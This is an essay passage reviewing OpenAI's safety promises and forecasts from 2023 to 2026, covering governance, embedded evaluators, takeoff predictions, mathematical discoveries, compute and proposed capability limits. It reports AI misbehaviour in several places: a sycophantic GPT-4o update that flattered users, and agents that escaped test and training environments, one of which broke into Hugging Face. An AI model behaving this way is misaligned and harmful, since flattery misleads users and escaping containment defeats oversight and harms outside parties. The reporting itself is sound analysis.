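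OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. All hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

In the earlier example, the investor whose $10 million grew to $5 billion would now keep all of it. The Foundation does better than before if OpenAI is moderately successful, because it now owns a quarter of the company and no longer has to wait for investors to reach their caps. It probably does much worse if AGI makes OpenAI enormously profitable, the case the caps were meant for. The change also removed the limit that OpenAI had said would keep it from taking catastrophic risks for profit.

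The attorneys general obtained some protections in return. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

These powers are more specific than anything Altman described in 2023. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, a problem the lawyer Tyler Whitmer discusses in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about the restructuring. A Foundation director who thinks the company is taking too much risk would mostly be overruling a decision they had helped make.

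Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins. A jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and the new structure stayed in place.

OpenAI also plans to list its shares on a stock market. In September 2026 Altman called the listing "ill-timed" given public concern about safety, and said it would not happen before 2027. He told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he had to pause or stop AI development. This assurance is much like the one he gave Fridman about resisting pressure, and it still depends largely on Altman. After a listing, employees could sell their shares easily and would see the same day how much money a pause had cost them, which could make it harder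 for the Foundation to impose a pause that Altman opposed.

### From independent audits to embedded assessors

In its February 2023 statement, OpenAI said it was important for companies like itself to "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems", and said it would give more detail later that year. At a Senate hearing in May, Altman said he would require audits by experts from outside both the company and its regulator.

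OpenAI brought in outside testers but kept considerable control over what they could publish. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report before it came out (METR, 2026).

Altman made a further promise in September 2026, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems, he said, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ten days after the pledge, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, including that the company should have time to fix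 problems before assessors publish them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four groups whose staff would work inside the company. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

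Apollo and Transluce have better terms than METR had in June. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable. If OpenAI's restrictions weaken Apollo's conclusions, Apollo can say so publicly. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, keeps editorial control of its report, and will disclose which requests for access the company refused.

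The access is still much narrower than an employee's, and Transluce says the two are "not comparable". Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary program but argued that it didn't meet Altman's pledge.

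The program also differs from the audits OpenAI described in 2023, which were supposed to come before a release. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. Transluce's complete findings go to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which could block a release in response. If the committee decided not to, Transluce could not warn the public before the model came out.

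## 2024 to 2026: how the claims about release, timelines and takeoff have fared

Outside assessors and board committees can do more when they have more time between models. In 2023 Altman hoped for short timelines followed by a slow takeoff, which would have given them years. He has since become more confident that timelines are short, but less sure that takeoff will be slow.

### Altman's forecasts since 2023

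When Altman returned to Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he repeated his preference but added, according to the transcript, "I do want to make sure we get that slow takeoff." He had stopped guessing when AGI would arrive because people define it so differently, but he expected "quite capable systems" by the end of the decade or somewhat sooner. He answered "No, definitely not" when Fridman asked whether AGI would bring a change on the scale of the singularity, the point at which AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it.

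His forecasts then got bolder. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", which, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, could mean five and a half years or almost 14. On 31 January 2025, answering questions on Reddit, he wrote that a fast takeoff, the outcome that had made him "very afraid" in 2023, seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years earlier.

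In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought the most significant use of AI might be to speed up AI research. He called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems do the research needed to build stronger ones, with little or no human work. He argued that progress would be much faster if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. Even so, he expected the change to come gradually and to feel manageable to the people living through it.

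Altman was using "takeoff" more loosely than he had in 2023. He claimed only that the models of June 2025 were smarter than people "in many ways", not that they matched people at everything. If takeoff started then, it has lasted a year and a half. That is longer than the one year he gave a fast takeoff in his two-by-two table, but far too short to show that it will last ten years.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the company's goal of automating its own research, with an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*. That December, Altman predicted that OpenAI would likely build superintelligence within ten years, according to The Decoder. In February 2026, he told an audience in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close" and that progress was faster than he had expected,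 according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026).

The research goal had softened by June 2026. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its own researchers. They added that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. But they did not forecast slower progress, and they expected AI systems doing AI research to determine its pace within a few years.

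### What OpenAI added to the GPT approach

In 2023 Altman thought superintelligence would need important extensions of the GPT approach, though he couldn't name them. A year later he told Fridman he expected a "new paradigm" that would let a model think longer about harder problems. OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024.

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but for a different purpose than in RLHF. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and training reinforces the reasoning that leads to correct answers. This training works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result. Because the model can reason for longer when given more computing power, a user can pay for more to get better answers from the same model.

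The method made a large difference. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared o1 with the earlier GPT-4o. Both had about the same error in predicting text, 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scored 142.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The gain came from what OpenAI did after the model had learned to predict text.

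Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, nevertheless argues that most of the newer methods are ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. On that view, reinforcement learning for reasoning extends the GPT approach rather than replacing it, which is roughly what Altman expected. Altman's forecast has held up, but few outcomes would have proved it wrong, because he had also allowed that small new ideas might be enough.

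### New science as the test of superintelligence

In 2023, Altman's test for superintelligence was whether a system could discover new fundamental science. OpenAI's models have since made major discoveries in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later over a sign error.

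Stronger results followed. On 24 November OpenAI settled how quickly a computer can carry out the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is one of the most widely used calculations in engineering. In the standard mathematical model, transforming n data points requires about n√(log n) operations, while the best methods known before took about n log n. For a million points, log n (to base 2) is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. In papers dated 4 December, an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. Lean, a proof-checking program, verified the main results in both cases.

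If mathematics counts as fundamental science, these models pass the test as Altman worded it in 2023. They do not clearly pass his later versions. In March 2024 he told Fridman that what mattered to him was a significant increase in the world's rate of scientific discovery. A computer can check a proof without an experiment, but a new drug still has to go through trials. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman conceded in December 2026 that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology when experiments are slow and data limited.

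In September 2025, Altman had proposed an even stricter test, discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" (Fortune, 2025). It is hard to show that a theorem meets this test. Mathematicians had failed to settle the Poincaré problem for decades, but they might have succeeded eventually.

The results also came sooner than OpenAI expected. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published that November, predicted "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. An OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture 13 months later. If OpenAI can misjudge the next year by this much, it may also fail to foresee a fast takeoff, even in its own laboratory.

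### Buying the overhang

One of OpenAI's reasons for wanting AGI soon was to avoid a compute overhang, a stock of hardware that developers could suddenly exploit with a new method. Since then the company has done much to enlarge that stock. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production. He later told Fridman he had never said he was raising $7 trillion, but he called computing power "the currency of the future" and wanted the world to invest heavily in producing much more of it.

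In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion over four years on data centers in the United States. By October the company had also announced deals with Nvidia, AMD and Samsung, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. Altman said at Stargate's Texas site that even the full buildout wouldn't meet demand for ChatGPT.

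Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, a 32-fold increase would take less than four years. OpenAI is only one of the buyers, but it is open to the criticism that a company worried about an overhang should not help create one.

Altman's remark about demand supports the reply that chips already in use are not an overhang. But OpenAI could move those chips from customers to a new research system within days. This is more tempting with models that reason for longer, because extra computing power directly improves their answers. Altman said in December 2026 that people would be able to use the next generation of models with "a ton of compute" to invent things that were impossible before (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). Methods are also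 becoming more efficient. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought that efficiency gains were a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The purchases don't refute the theory of compute overhang, but they make it a poor justification for what OpenAI has done.

### Iterative deployment under strain

Altman told Fridman in March 2024 that releases still felt like sudden leaps to many people and that OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark". He wondered whether the company should release models even more gradually.

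In April 2025, the policy worked much as he had described it. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update within days. It said it had started using ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, which had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Yudkowsky had criticized "thumbs up" training in his TED talk two years before.

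This was an easy case for iterative deployment because flattery shows up in ordinary conversation and OpenAI could restore the old version on its own servers. The problem was also partly avoidable, since some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company went ahead because its other tests looked good.

A year later, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out". But he wrote that it was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that there would be periods when the company had to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

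That July, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the company's response in August. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk policy, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to tbreak. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused some of its training too (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment.

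Lawfare reported in October that OpenAI had initially restricted access to GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

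The faults behind these incidents caused trouble before release, so public use could not have revealed them in time. Altman's 2023 argument was based on the idea that a model begins to affect the world at launch, which is no longer true of agents that can break out of a test. Containing such agents is an unsolved problem, which Altman discussed in an October interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026).

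Keeping the strongest models inside the company also means that users learn about weaker systems, and OpenAI has to hope that what they learn applies to models the public has never tried. OpenAI can publish an unreleased model's results, as it did with the October mathematics papers, and it can let outsiders assess the model. These steps tell people something about what is coming, but they don't give schools, employers and legislatures any practice in living with it, which was a large part of Altman's reason for releasing models early. He also warned in 2023 about the gap between private and public systems, which grows fastest if the private systems are used to help build their successors.

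Releasing a dangerous model to close the gap would be worse. Iterative deployment still makes sense for products like GPT-4o, but it can't be the main protection against systems that are too risky to deploy.

### The proposal to limit superintelligence

According to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*, by August 2026 Altman was describing two broad dangers: that a few powerful companies would control AI, and that AI would escape human control. In November he said control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and that he and Greg Brockman agreed handing it over would be a "terrible idea" (EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026)).

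In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. They wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind, and said OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

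Altman went further on the a16z podcast, released on 6 December. He now thought people were "on the eve of the singularity". His confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high", so he thought the world would need limits on how fast and how far it could go. He considered these limits more important than a rule that everybody should get to use new models before their developers use them for automated research. That rule would have extended iterative deployment to self-improving AI, but he had decided it was not enough. As a "natural-born tech accelerationist", he found this conclusion hard to accept. He doubted the limits would have to last forever, because he expected people to get smarter too.

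OpenAI had already raised the idea of limits on computing power in February 2023, and Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* put solving alignment ahead of spreading access to superintelligence. But in 2023 a slowdown was something for later. By the end of 2026 OpenAI had stopped some of its own training and named a way to measure when everyone should stop. Altman and Brockman still call it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI and still want rivals to accept the same limits. Their limits would also loosen, whereas Yudkowsky's would tighten as algorithms improved.

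They favor perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. A model gives each possible next fragment of text a probability. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI runs the test on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

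Mowshowitz thought perplexity could be a good measure of progress alongside others, and thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that could help its competitors. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, objected that each company tests its models on its own code, so their scores aren't comparable. He added that if a rule limits only this early stage of training, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Anthropic warned "may be a more dangerous path". The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 supports Kaplan's argument, since a limit on perplexity would have treated the two models as equals. Perplexity also has no obvious human equivalent, which makes it hard to use in limiting how smart AI may become relative to people.

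Other critics doubted that the proposal would restrain anyone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of a technology he was building. That is a little unfair after the pauses of 2026. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave some sign that rivals might slow down as well. He called for a "speed limit" on AI, delayed the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

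Downes has the better point. Altman and Brockman gave no number for the first threshold, saying only that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also didn't say who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without these details, nobody could yet say that OpenAI had broken a limit it had proposed. Accounts of the podcast differ on who would set the limits. Sanders describes a task for governments, and Stanciuc an agreement among AI companies. Amodei's 14 days are short, but anyone with access to Anthropic's records could tell whether the company had kept to them.
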